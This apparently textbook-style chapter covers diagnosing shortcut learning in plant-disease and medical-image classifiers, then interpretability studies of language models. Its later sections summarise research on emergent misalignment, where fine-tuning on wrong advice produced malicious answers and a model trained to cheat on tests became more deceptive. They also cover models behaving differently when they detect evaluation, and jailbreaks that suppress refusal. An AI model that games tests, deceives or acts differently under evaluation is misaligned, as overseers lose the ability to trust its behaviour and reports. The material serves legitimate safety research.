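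Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, trained classifiers on the 54,306 PlantVillage photographs, which cover 38 combinations of crop and disease (or no disease). The best network scored 99.35% on photographs it hadn't been trained on. The researchers then gathered 121 images through a web search, and one researcher checked each image by eye. Accuracy on these images was 31.4%, compared with 2.6% for guessing. When the researchers supplied the name of the crop, accuracy rose to 47.9%.

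The 99.35% and 31.4% figures belong to different networks, although people often quote them as a fall in one network's accuracy. The network that scored 31.4% on web images was trained on leaves with the background cut out, and had scored 99.24% on PlantVillage. Its training images had no backdrops, so it can hardly have failed because it learned to associate a plain backdrop with a disease. The sample of web images was also small, so the true accuracy on such images could be anywhere from about 24% to 40%. Testing on web images also isn't a field trial, although later papers sometimes treat it as one.

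More recent studies mostly test on PlantDoc. *Quantifying the reliability gap in cross-domain plant disease classification* (Xiang, Shi and Zhu, 2026) used 2,081 PlantDoc images, cropped to the leaf, from 21 classes that the two collections share. *TinyCNN* used 252 images from 27 classes. *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* reports F1 scores instead of accuracy.

| Study | Network | PlantVillage | PlantDoc |
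|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 99.73% | 32.05% |
| *TinyCNN* | MobileNetV2 | 99.77% | 28.57% |
| *TinyCNN* | TinyCNN | 98.88% | 13.10% |
| *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* | Single network, F1 score | 98.91% | 11.46% |

*GreenAid* cites a study in which a vision transformer trained on PlantVillage scored 48% on PlantDoc, while a version with several specialised sub-networks scored 68%.

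Part of the fall would happen without any shortcut, because PlantDoc is harder. *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026) reports 59% to 64% on PlantDoc for its conventional classifiers, presumably after training on PlantDoc's own images. If about 62% is the best such a network can do there, then about 38 points of ResNet-50's 68-point fall reflect harder images and a smaller training set, and about 30 points reflect the move from laboratory to field. This division is rough, because the two studies used different classes and prepared the images differently.

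Transfer from field to lab works somewhat better. In *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition*, a network trained on PlantDoc scored 31.87% on PlantVillage, nearly three times the score in the other direction, although PlantDoc is about a tenth the size of PlantVillage. The paper suggests that networks learn more transferable features from cluttered photographs, but PlantVillage images may also just be easier to classify.

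The networks' confidence scores give little warning of these errors. On the PlantDoc images, ResNet-50 assigned its predictions an average probability of 79.8%, but only 32% were correct. Xiang and colleagues then excluded about a fifth of the images, those with the least certain predictions, and 64% of the remaining predictions were still wrong.

### What the background predicts

In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) reduced every PlantVillage photograph to eight pixels, one from each corner and one from the middle of each side. These pixels show only the background, with no information about lesions. A random forest classifier trained on them identified the crop and disease in 49.0% of test images. The same method scored 11.7% on MNIST digits, where guessing scores 10%, so it doesn't score high on every dataset with plain borders.

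The 49.0% may be somewhat too high. Mohanty and colleagues point out that PlantVillage often contains several photographs of the same leaf, and they kept all of these together in either the training or the test set. Noyan split the images at random. Two photographs of one leaf probably have nearly the same background, so the classifier could have matched some test images to training photographs of the same leaf. The test is worth repeating with all photographs of each leaf kept in the same set.

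Noyan attributes the link between the grey or black paper background and disease labels to capture bias, meaning differences in how people took the photographs. The photographers worked outdoors on sunny and cloudy days, and if they photographed one disease in a single session, the light that day would affect every image of that disease. It would affect the leaf as well as the paper, so cutting out the background wouldn't remove the bias. This could help explain why Mohanty's network failed even without backgrounds. Mohanty and colleagues also found very strong colour casts in some parts of PlantVillage, which they corrected when they cut out the leaves.

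Noyan tried to show that the bias remains in the leaf by predicting the class from a single number, the blur of the image. Accuracy was 11.7% for whole images and 10.0% for leaves without backgrounds. The stated chance level of 2.6% assumes classes of equal size, but the largest PlantVillage class, citrus greening in oranges, makes up about a tenth of the images, so always guessing it would score about 10%. The blur result is therefore weak evidence. The eight-pixel result is far above both baselines.

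The eight-pixel result shows that a shortcut was available, but not whether any network used it. In *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*, Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026) tested a trained network on three versions of each image from a 15-class subset of PlantVillage. The network scored 98.97% on the original images, 96.62% on the leaf against a black background, and 23.58% on the background with the leaf masked out. Always choosing the largest class would score about 15.5%, so the network got little from the background alone. The masks also left the leaf's outline visible, which could account for some of the difference between 23.58% and 15.5%.

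But in the last stage of that network's training, a third of the images showed leaves on a black background and another third had random backgrounds. Molhi and colleagues report the three-way test only for the finished network, so we can't tell from the scores how much an ordinary network relies on the background or how much this special training helped.

### When the background outweighs the lesion

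Even a network that recognises the disease perfectly well can fail in the field, if it gives more weight to something else. Suppose a classifier computes

score = 2b + l

where b describes the background and l the lesion. Each is +1 if it suggests disease and −1 if it suggests a healthy leaf, and the network answers "diseased" if the score is positive. In the laboratory, b matches the true label 95% of the time. In the field it matches 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The lesion matches the label 90% of the time in both.

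Since 2b is always larger than l, the answer always follows the background. Accuracy is 95% in the laboratory and 50% in the field. A classifier that used l alone would score 90% in both, but someone choosing between the two by laboratory accuracy would pick the one that does worse in the field.

The table shows where the errors come from, assuming that the two features err independently and that the two labels are equally common.

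| Background matches label | Lesion matches label | Share of laboratory images | Share of field images | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 85.5% | 45% | Right |
| Yes | No | 9.5% | 5% | Right |
| No | Yes | 4.5% | 45% | Wrong |
| No | No | 0.5% | 5% | Wrong |

The third row is the most important. On 45% of field images, the network represents the lesion correctly but still gives the wrong answer. Images of this kind, with a misleading background, also make up 5% of the laboratory data. An investigator who can label the backgrounds can find the problem before any field test, because accuracy on these laboratory images is zero.

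The example also produces the kind of overconfidence that Xiang and colleagues measured. If training set the weights to match the laboratory evidence exactly, each weight would be its feature's log-odds, ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the background and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the lesion. The background would still decide every answer. Average confidence would be 95% in the laboratory, equal to the accuracy, and 84% in the field, where accuracy is 50%.

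### Probing for laboratory and field

In a real network nobody knows in advance which direction represents b. One way to look for it is to train a probe that tells laboratory activations from field activations:

1. Take images of one class from both settings and record their pooled activations at a chosen layer.
2. Train a linear probe on some of them to predict which setting an image came from, and test it on the rest.
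3. Compute the displacement Δ, the average field activation vector minus the average laboratory one.
4. Compute u · Δ, where u is the weight vector of the correct class minus that of the class the network wrongly chose.

Laboratory and field images must be compared within one class. In the example, half of all backgrounds suggest disease in either setting, so b averages zero in both, and a probe trained on all the images together would detect no difference in b between the settings. Among diseased leaves, b averages 0.9 in the laboratory and 0 in the field, while l averages 0.8 in both. The average score for a diseased leaf therefore falls from 2.6 to 0.8, entirely because of the background.

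A probe trained to tell field photographs from laboratory ones will usually succeed almost perfectly, because the two look very different. Xiang and colleagues found that the two collections differ by 3.9 standard deviations in average colour saturation and by 3.3 in the density of edges near the border. High probe accuracy is therefore expected, and it is more useful to check whether the class readout uses the directions that separate the two settings.

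The readout in the earlier three-neuron example was u = (1, −4, 0.5). If the average activations shift by Δ = (2, 0.5, 0) between lab and field, the average score changes by u · Δ = 2 − 2 = 0. A much smaller shift of (0, 0.3, 0) changes the score by −1.2, which was enough to change the answer in that example. Changes in opposite directions can cancel in an average, so the investigator should also compute the change in score for individual images.

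The probe's weights aren't the best choice for step 4 because a good probe, like the Mahalanobis distance, gives less weight to activations that vary a lot within each setting, even when their averages differ between settings and the classifier relies on them. The probe is more useful for testing whether one direction is enough. The investigator removes that direction from every activation vector and trains a second probe. If the second probe still separates the settings easily, the difference occupies several directions, and the investigator has to check the class readout against all of them. In layers before the last hidden layer, the gradient of the score difference replaces u, as it did for single neurons.

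Suppose the field only shifted and stretched each activation, as the scanners in the previous section seemed to do. Correcting the averages and spreads should then restore most of the accuracy. Xiang and colleagues tried this on the last hidden layer of ResNet-50. They replaced each laboratory activation h with

h̃ = σₜ(h − μₛ)/σₛ + μₜ

where μₛ and σₛ are the activation's mean and standard deviation in the laboratory, and μₜ and σₜ are the same quantities for a sample of field images. A new linear classifier trained on the corrected activations scored 36.6% in the field, up from 32.1%. Most of the fall therefore has some other cause, such as a feature whose relation to the label has changed.

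They also trained a small network to classify the diseases while making its representation useless for telling laboratory photographs from field ones. Accuracy dropped to 25.2%. One possible reason is that the directions that distinguish the two kinds of photograph also contain information about disease, since field photographs may show different stages of it. The drop in accuracy is a reason not to simply delete whatever a laboratory-or-field probe finds.

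### Grouping explanations to find odd decisions

A probe needs images from the field. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found a way to detect some shortcuts in the original data. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) Their method, spectral relevance analysis, has four steps:

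1. For each image of a class, compute a heat map of how much each pixel contributed to the class's score.
2. Shrink the maps to one small size.
3. Cluster the maps by similarity.
4. Look at the images in each cluster, especially clusters that are unusually compact or separate.

When they applied this to photographs of horses, one cluster had heat maps concentrated on the same small area near the bottom of the image. That area contained a photographer's source tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The classifier, which was an older type rather than a deep network, was recognising the tag. It missed the horse when the tag was removed from a horse picture, and it labelled a picture of a car "horse" when the tag was added.

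Clustering the heat maps saves the investigator from looking through thousands of them, and it doesn't require a guess about the shortcut. It worked well for the tag partly because the tag was always in the same place. Soil or a hand can be anywhere in a field photograph, so the maps of two images that share a shortcut may look different. The investigator could instead cluster the channels' contributions after pooling, which don't depend on position.

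For crop networks, researchers have so far mostly looked at individual heat maps, and some of the numbers they report are easy to misread. *TinyCNN* reports that over 80% of the heat map fell outside the leaf in every PlantDoc image it displays, including images the network classified correctly. But if a leaf fills only a fifth of the image, a heat map spread evenly over the image would also fall 80% outside the leaf. The number would be easier to interpret alongside the leaf's share of the image area and the same measurement for laboratory photographs.

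Xiang and colleagues measured how much of the map fell in the outer 20% of an image's width and height. For one tomato disease, this rose from 15% on a laboratory photograph to 55% on a field photograph, and the network classified both correctly. If the strip is 20% wide on every side, it covers 64% of the image, so a map spread evenly over the image would have 64% of its total there, more than the field photograph's 55%. Their field images were also cropped to the leaf, so the border may well have contained leaf. Their four pairs of images suggest that the network used different parts of the image in the field, but are too few to establish it.

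### Describing a classifier's biases in words

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, go further and produce a written report on what a classifier responds to, without using any of its training images. The method is a form of feature visualisation that searches over words instead of pixels:

1. A language model fills in the blanks in a sentence.
2. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, draws a picture from the sentence.
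3. The classifier scores the picture for the chosen class.
4. The gradient of that score adjusts a list of numbers that steers the language model's choice of words, and the cycle repeats.

Finding the words takes about ten minutes per class. For the written report, the system generates 50 pictures that the classifier assigns strongly to the class, captions them with another model, and has a language model summarise the captions. In one ImageNet classifier, none of the five most active features for "dog sled" involved a sled.

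The best evidence that the words are useful comes from repairing classifiers. Waterbirds is a standard test set in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and researchers measure accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits in which few of the blond people are men, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Carnemolla and colleagues used the discovered words to sort the training images into groups, then trained a new classifier to reduce its error on the worst-performing group.

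| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 62.6% | 94.9% | 47.7% |
| Groups from human labels | 91.5% | 89.9% | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| Groups from DEXTER's words | 92.0% | 90.5% | 91.7% | 91.3% |

The words did about as well as human labels. Finding the words required no data, but the repair still needed the training images. Average accuracy also fell by three to five points, as expected when a classifier stops using a feature that usually helps.

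The evidence for the reports themselves is weaker. Carnemolla and colleagues trained age classifiers on sets of faces with and without an imbalance between men and women, then asked people to rate the reports, which averaged 4.0 out of 5. But the raters already knew which biases the data contained, and they rated the reports on the balanced classifiers nearly as highly. It would be more convincing if people who knew nothing about the data could use the reports to tell which classifier was biased.

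The picture generator or the language model may also add details that don't affect the classifier. To check this, the researchers added the most prominent cue from each report to the prompt for new pictures, and the classifier's activation increased. For crops, a method of this kind could probably find "grey paper". It seems less likely to find a faint colour cast, which is hard to describe in a few words and hard for a generator to reproduce.

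### Editing the suspected feature

The most direct way to check a suspected feature is to change it in the image and leave everything else alone, as in the noodle test. For crop photographs, the investigator can cut out a diseased leaf and paste it onto the background from a photo of a healthy one. In the toy classifier, this changes b from +1 to −1 and the score from 3 to −1, so the classifier's answer changes to "healthy" although the lesion is still there.

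Cutting and pasting leaves unnatural edges, which could change the network's answer by themselves. A good control is to paste the same leaf onto a background from another image of its own class. If the answer changes on 40% of images when the background comes from another class and on 5% when it comes from the same class, the background's class accounts for about 35 percentage points. Swapping backgrounds is a stricter test than masking them because it makes the lesion and the background indicate different classes. Swapping won't detect capture bias on the leaf itself. To test for that, the investigator could give a diseased leaf the average colour and brightness of the healthy class and check whether the network then classifies it as healthy.

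### Hospitals as shortcuts

Medical images give clearer evidence, because hospitals keep records of where each image came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.861.

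A network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University. Other networks correctly identified the source of at least 99.95% of the X-rays from each system. This shows that a network could easily detect an X-ray's source and use it as a shortcut, but the lower score on the Indiana images could have had other causes.

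Zech and colleagues therefore trained networks on subsets of the data in which the two hospitals had either the same rate of pneumonia or rates that differed tenfold. The networks trained with equal rates did about as well on Indiana's images as on images from those two hospitals. The networks trained with a tenfold difference did better than these on images from the two hospitals, but no better on Indiana's. Since only the rates of disease had been changed, this is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis.

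Early datasets for COVID-19 had the same flaw in a more extreme form. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined networks trained on X-rays of infected and uninfected patients that came from different sources, so the label could be predicted from the source alone. The networks were highly accurate on images from those sources and much less accurate on images from new hospitals. Heat maps highlighted text markers and the edges of the X-rays as well as the lungs, and editing such features by hand changed the networks' output.

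DeGrave and colleagues warn that a shortcut can still work in a test at a second hospital, which people often treat as the decisive check. If both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a network that detects the machine will pass the test.

Large general-purpose pathology networks, which other researchers build on, also have this problem. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong and colleagues (2025) found that all ten of the networks they examined strongly represented the medical centre a tissue image came from. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises their results, the centre could be identified with 93% to 99% accuracy from the activations of all but one model. The centre was easier to predict than the type of cancer.

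As with scanners, being able to identify the centre from a network's activations doesn't prove that the centre causes errors, so de Jong and colleagues also examined the mistakes of cancer classifiers built on these networks. They traced the mistakes to images of other cancer types from the same centre, which lay close to the misclassified image in activation space. An investigator can easily make the same check by finding the nearest training images of the wrongly predicted class and counting how many share the misclassified image's source. The investigator also needs the same count for correctly classified images, because a centre that supplied most of the training data will supply most of their neighbours too.

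De Jong and colleagues measure this balance with a robustness index, which essentially compares how many of an image's nearest neighbours share its biological class with how many share its centre. Only one of the ten models, Virchow2, scored above 1, the point where biology begins to dominate. A later study by Kömen and colleagues scored 20 models between 0.463 and 0.877 on a scale where 1 means full robustness. Models with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69).

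The scanner is only one part of a centre's signature. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* describes the benchmark behind those scores as covering 28 biological classes from 34 centres, which also differ in staining, surgical technique and laboratory procedure. Kömen and colleagues standardised the image colours and corrected the activations for each centre, but accuracy still fell between centres. Some of the signature may reflect real biology, since hospitals treat different patients, so removing every trace of the centre could remove that biology too.

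### Missing or outweighed

The toy classifier's hidden layer represented the lesion, but the background outweighed it. Changing the last layer's weights is enough to fix that. A different network might score the same 50% in the field because it never learned to represent lesions, in which case somebody has to retrain its earlier layers, probably on new photographs.

To test whether the network lacks features useful in the field or has them but uses them badly, the investigator freezes the network, trains a new linear readout on its last hidden layer using labelled field images, and tests it on other field images. For comparison, the investigator also trains a copy of the whole network on the same labelled images. Suppose the original network scores 32% in the field, the new readout 55% and the retrained network 62%. Then 23 of the 30 points gained by retraining could be recovered using features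 already in the hidden layer, and the other seven needed new features.

The field images make this test informative. Xiang and colleagues used PlantVillage images to train new readouts on five frozen networks that had learned from general image collections. All five scored 98% or more on PlantVillage's laboratory images, but between 28% and 43% on PlantDoc's field images. The low scores can't show that the networks lacked lesion features, because a readout trained on laboratory images is likely to rely on laboratory shortcuts. The differences between networks do show that the choice of representation matters. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, scored 43.2% on PlantDoc, and a frozen ResNet-50 scored 28.0%.

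A failed readout is also weaker evidence than a successful one. ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations in its last hidden layer, so a readout for 21 classes has 43,008 weights to learn. Xiang and colleagues had set aside 199 field images for calibration. A readout trained on so few images could easily miss a lesion feature that is present. The feature might also be in a form that no linear readout can use, or in an earlier layer. Testing several layers, and adding images until the score levels off, makes it safer to conclude that the feature is missing.

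*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) uses the same idea to repair a network. The network is trained normally, then only its last layer is retrained on a small set of images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. For Waterbirds, that set has equal numbers of each type of bird on each background. This method matched or beat much more complicated ones on the standard tests, with far less computation. It also made large ImageNet classifiers rely less on background and texture.

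The toy example shows why such a small change can work. On field images, the background matches the label half the time, so its ideal weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, while the lesion's is still 2.20. Retraining the two weights on enough field images would raise accuracy from 50% to 90% without changing the network's representations. The method's success on benchmarks suggests that networks often learn the right feature in ordinary training, even when a shortcut dominates their answers.

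Later work found limits to last-layer retraining. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found that the network's design and earlier training strongly affect how good its features are, and that retraining the last layer can't make up for poor ones. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical images. It could improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, but the retrained classifiers remained susceptible to the shortcut.

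Collecting the retraining images is also difficult, because the investigator has to know what the shortcut is to exclude it. The Waterbirds designers knew because they built the shortcut in. For PlantVillage, balancing the paper backgrounds would not remove any colour cast on the leaves, and the new last layer could still use it. Field photographs avoid this cast, but if they all come from one farm, the last layer may learn that farm's soil instead. The investigator should therefore collect retraining images from several farms and hold out at least one farm for the test.

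## Investigating unexpected behaviour in language models

A language model divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. This gives an activation vector for every token at every layer, so a 500-token conversation in a 40-layer model produces 20,000 vectors. The investigator has to choose which tokens to compare as well as which layers. Averaging over tokens, like pooling over positions in an image, can hide a small local change.

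Text also can't be changed in tiny increments, the way a pixel can be shifted by two brightness steps. Replacing even one word may change the meaning, so investigators can't add a matched amount of random noise to the wording of a prompt. Instead, they compare two prompts that differ in a few chosen words, or give the same prompt to two versions of a model. When two versions receive the same prompt, any difference in their activations must come from the training.

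A language model in the field has to respond to whatever people ask. Its responses don't come from a fixed list of classes, and often no single answer is right, so researchers usually have a second language model grade them. The model being tested also chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer once and a harmful one the next time. Researchers therefore report results as rates over many responses.

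### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's activations.

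They first showed that the effect doesn't depend on code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on any set of wrong answers made the model misbehave broadly, but fine-tuning on correct answers didn't. After training on wrong car advice, for example, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misbehaviour than obviously wrong ones.

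To measure the misbehaviour, the researchers asked each model 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o graded each response from 1 to 5. Responses graded 4 or 5 counted as misaligned, meaning they showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The researchers also read a sample of the high-scoring responses to check the grader.

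### The features that grew

A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions, supplied the features to compare. This one had 2.1 million features, of which 64 were active for each token, and the researchers had trained it on the middle layer of GPT-4o as it was before its training as a chat assistant. The search had six steps:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the 44 questions and average each feature's strength over the tokens.
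2. Subtract the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's, rank the features by how much they grew, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations at every token, and grade the responses.
4. Take the 40 features that caused the most misalignment and repeat the test at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75. For each feature, use the highest strength at which no more than 10% of responses are incoherent.
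5. Subtract the strongest features' directions from the activations of the misaligned models, and check whether they behave better.
6. Read the documents that activate each of these features most.

Steering means adding a feature's direction to the activations: h ← h + s·m·v, where h is the activation vector, v is the feature's direction scaled to length one, m is the typical length of an activation vector in that layer, and s is the strength. If m is 50, a strength of 0.4 adds a vector of length 20, which is a large change compared with most of the attacks on images. The limit on incoherence matters because a model steered too strongly produces nonsense, and a grader could mistake some of it for malice.

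Steering towards the ten selected features made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The first result was partly guaranteed, because the researchers selected the features for doing well on that test. The second is better evidence, especially as it held in models trained on different kinds of bad data.

The most powerful feature, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", was tenth on the list of features that grew. In ordinary documents, it responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters, and steering the model towards it made the model answer like a comic-book villain. It also responded to prompts that try to turn the assistant into a rule-breaking character, and distinguished them from harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.96. Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, such as satirical bad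 advice.

The researchers suggest that the model learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, including malicious and sarcastic ones. These characters give bad advice, so strengthening them makes the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data more probable. They also do many other bad things, so the misbehaviour spreads. To test this, the researchers steered the original model towards the toxic persona without any fine-tuning and measured its loss on each dataset. The loss fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice, which shows that training on wrong advice directly rewards strengthening the toxic persona.

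However, the toxic persona alone can't explain all of the misbehaviour. Steering towards it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which steering towards a sarcasm feature could cause. None of the fine-tuned models misbehaved in quite the same pattern as a model steered with a single feature.

### An early warning, with gaps

The toxic persona feature became more active before the misbehaviour appeared. When Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect data, the misalignment score stayed at 0% until incorrect answers made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. The feature was already substantially more active at 5%. It also became more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests, which had a misalignment score of 0% on the 44 questions but had become more deceptive in other tests.

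The search is harder when nobody knows which behaviour to look for. The researchers repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions, and the toxic persona feature ranked 58th out of 2.1 million. The three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. An investigator could have found these four by reading about a hundred descriptions, though two of the ten features weren't in the top 1,000. Steering would still require a way to measure the misbehaviour.

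A low reading doesn't prove good behaviour, either. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written answers sometimes made it slightly incoherent and led to a few misaligned responses, but the toxic persona was hardly active in those models. Wang and colleagues think a different mechanism was responsible.

Repairing a model that had learned from insecure code took surprisingly little training. Training it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and the same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. After the health training, however, the toxic persona feature remained above its original level, and the model still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The 44 questions alone would not have revealed either problem.

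Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, a grader could detect it, and the fine-tuning was so short that an autoencoder trained on the original model still worked on the fine-tuned one.

### Follow-up studies and a disagreement

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the same kind of search but improves the comparison. It ranks features by how much stronger they are in the misaligned model than in a model fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field. Suppose a feature for cars has an average strength of 0.1 in the original model and 0.9 after training on either good or bad car advice. The feature is 0.8 stronger in the misaligned model than in the original, but equally strong in the model trained on good advice, so it can't explain why the two fine-tuned models behave differently.

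*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) tests whether the persona is necessary for misbehaviour. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice until about 21% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the persona direction from the model's activations reduced the rate to about 10%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. The persona therefore accounts for only about half of the misbehaviour in this model.

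The same experiment casts some doubt on the idea of one shared persona, because removing a direction taken from a model trained on different bad data didn't stop the misbehaviour. By contrast, Soligo and colleagues found a single direction whose removal improved many misaligned models, and Wang and colleagues' features also worked across datasets. These teams used different models and found their directions in different ways, so their results may conflict less than they appear to. An investigator should still derive the direction from the model that failed.

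If fine-tuning only strengthens characters the model had already learned, the directions representing them should exist before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this. The researchers extracted a small set of persona directions before training any misaligned model, then showed by intervention that the misbehaviour depends on them, using random directions as a control. This is better evidence than a direction found after fine-tuning, which might only describe the result of the training.

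*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions the word "emergent" and uses the similarity of representations to examine whether the spread from narrow to broad misbehaviour is surprising given how the original model represents the two. If the original model already represents bad medical advice and malicious answers similarly, the spread is surprising only by human expectations, and an investigator might be able to predict it from the activations before any fine-tuning.

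### Probes for tests and real use

A language model could also do well in safety tests and badly in real use because it responds differently when a prompt looks like a test. Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell tests from real use. Researchers usually look for it with a probe trained on activations from test prompts and real conversations, much like the probe for laboratory and field photographs.

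Such probes often work. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) trained them on 35 openly available models, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.86 on a model with only about a billion parameters, so detecting the difference may not take much understanding. In half of the models, the best layer for probing was in the first 46% of the network. Changing the models' behaviour was harder than detecting the difference, and required strong steering at several layers at once.

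The main objection is that test questions look different from ordinary requests. Many are multiple-choice questions or word problems, and a probe could be detecting only that layout. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated layout from purpose by using four sets of prompts on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She trained one probe in the usual way, on standard test questions and real user prompts, and another on all four sets. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

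| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational lines from a test dataset | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real user prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real user prompts rewritten as test questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's predictions tracked the prompts' layout almost perfectly. Rewriting user prompts in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had practically no effect. Devbunova had also matched the lengths of the two training sets, so neither tone nor length explains the result.

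The usual probe's errors are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. A person who saw a user's question rewritten with four lettered options would probably also call it a test. The conversational lines are the openings of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark, and an opening line may contain no sign of a test. The second probe, which was trained on other lines from the same dataset, could therefore have reached 100% by learning that dataset's style rather than by recognising tests. Testing it on conversational tests from a source not used in its training would show whether it can recognise them without relying on that style.

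Both probes also classified all 920 prompts from four sets of safety tests as real use. According to Devbunova, probes in earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues had instead consistently flagged safety tests as evaluations. The training prompts evidently have a large effect on what such a probe detects.

Matched pairs of prompts can prevent a probe from relying on layout. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) derives its direction from 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style and length, where one prompt mentions a benchmark or test and the other asks for help. However, a probe may detect only the word "benchmark". The datasets used to check the direction also include school mathematics problems and real chats, which again differ in layout.

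An explanation of a model's behaviour is easier to check when researchers have deliberately trained that behaviour into the model. Devbunova describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently under evaluation, then found a direction in its hidden representations whose removal suppressed that behaviour. This shows that a single direction can control such behaviour, though a model that acquired it in ordinary training might represent it less neatly.

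### Harmful requests when a safeguard fails

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but some prompts get past this training. The model may not have represented the request as harmful, or it may have done so and complied anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models represent whether a request is harmful and whether to refuse it separately, at different tokens. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for harmfulness and refusal differed most in the late layers.

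*HARC* suggests that some successful attacks suppress the refusal direction whether or not the harmfulness signal is still present. The crop classifier failed in a similar way when it represented the lesion correctly but gave more weight to the background. If so, a monitor that reads the harmfulness direction could catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. This is still a hypothesis, and other failures may remove the harmfulness signal too.

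### Turning activations into words

Features and probes both require someone to interpret a direction or choose a property in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a method called the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation vector into a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude, Anthropic's family of language models.

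An older method, the logit lens, multiplies a middle layer's activations by the weights that normally turn the last layer's activations into scores for each word. This assumes that both layers use the same directions for the same things, which is often untrue early in the network. The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = W · norm(J h)

The derivative ∂h_final / ∂h is a matrix that describes how a small change in the chosen layer's activations, h, would change the last layer's activations at the same token and at later ones. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over 1,000 prompts, so the result reflects what an activation usually leads the model to say rather than its effect in one prompt. W contains the output weights for each word, and "norm" rescales the vector as the model does.

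Suppose the activations are (2, 1) and the output weights are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "spider". The logit lens gives "cat" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 1. If the later layers swap the two numbers, J h is (1, 2), and the Jacobian lens correctly ranks "spider" first. (The example leaves out the rescaling.)

### Checking the readings

A plausible word from the lens is weak evidence, for the same reason that a plausible label for a neuron is. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested the lens's readings by changing the activations and watching the output. They gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the readings from the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations, leaving everything else unchanged, and the answer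 changed from 8 to 6.

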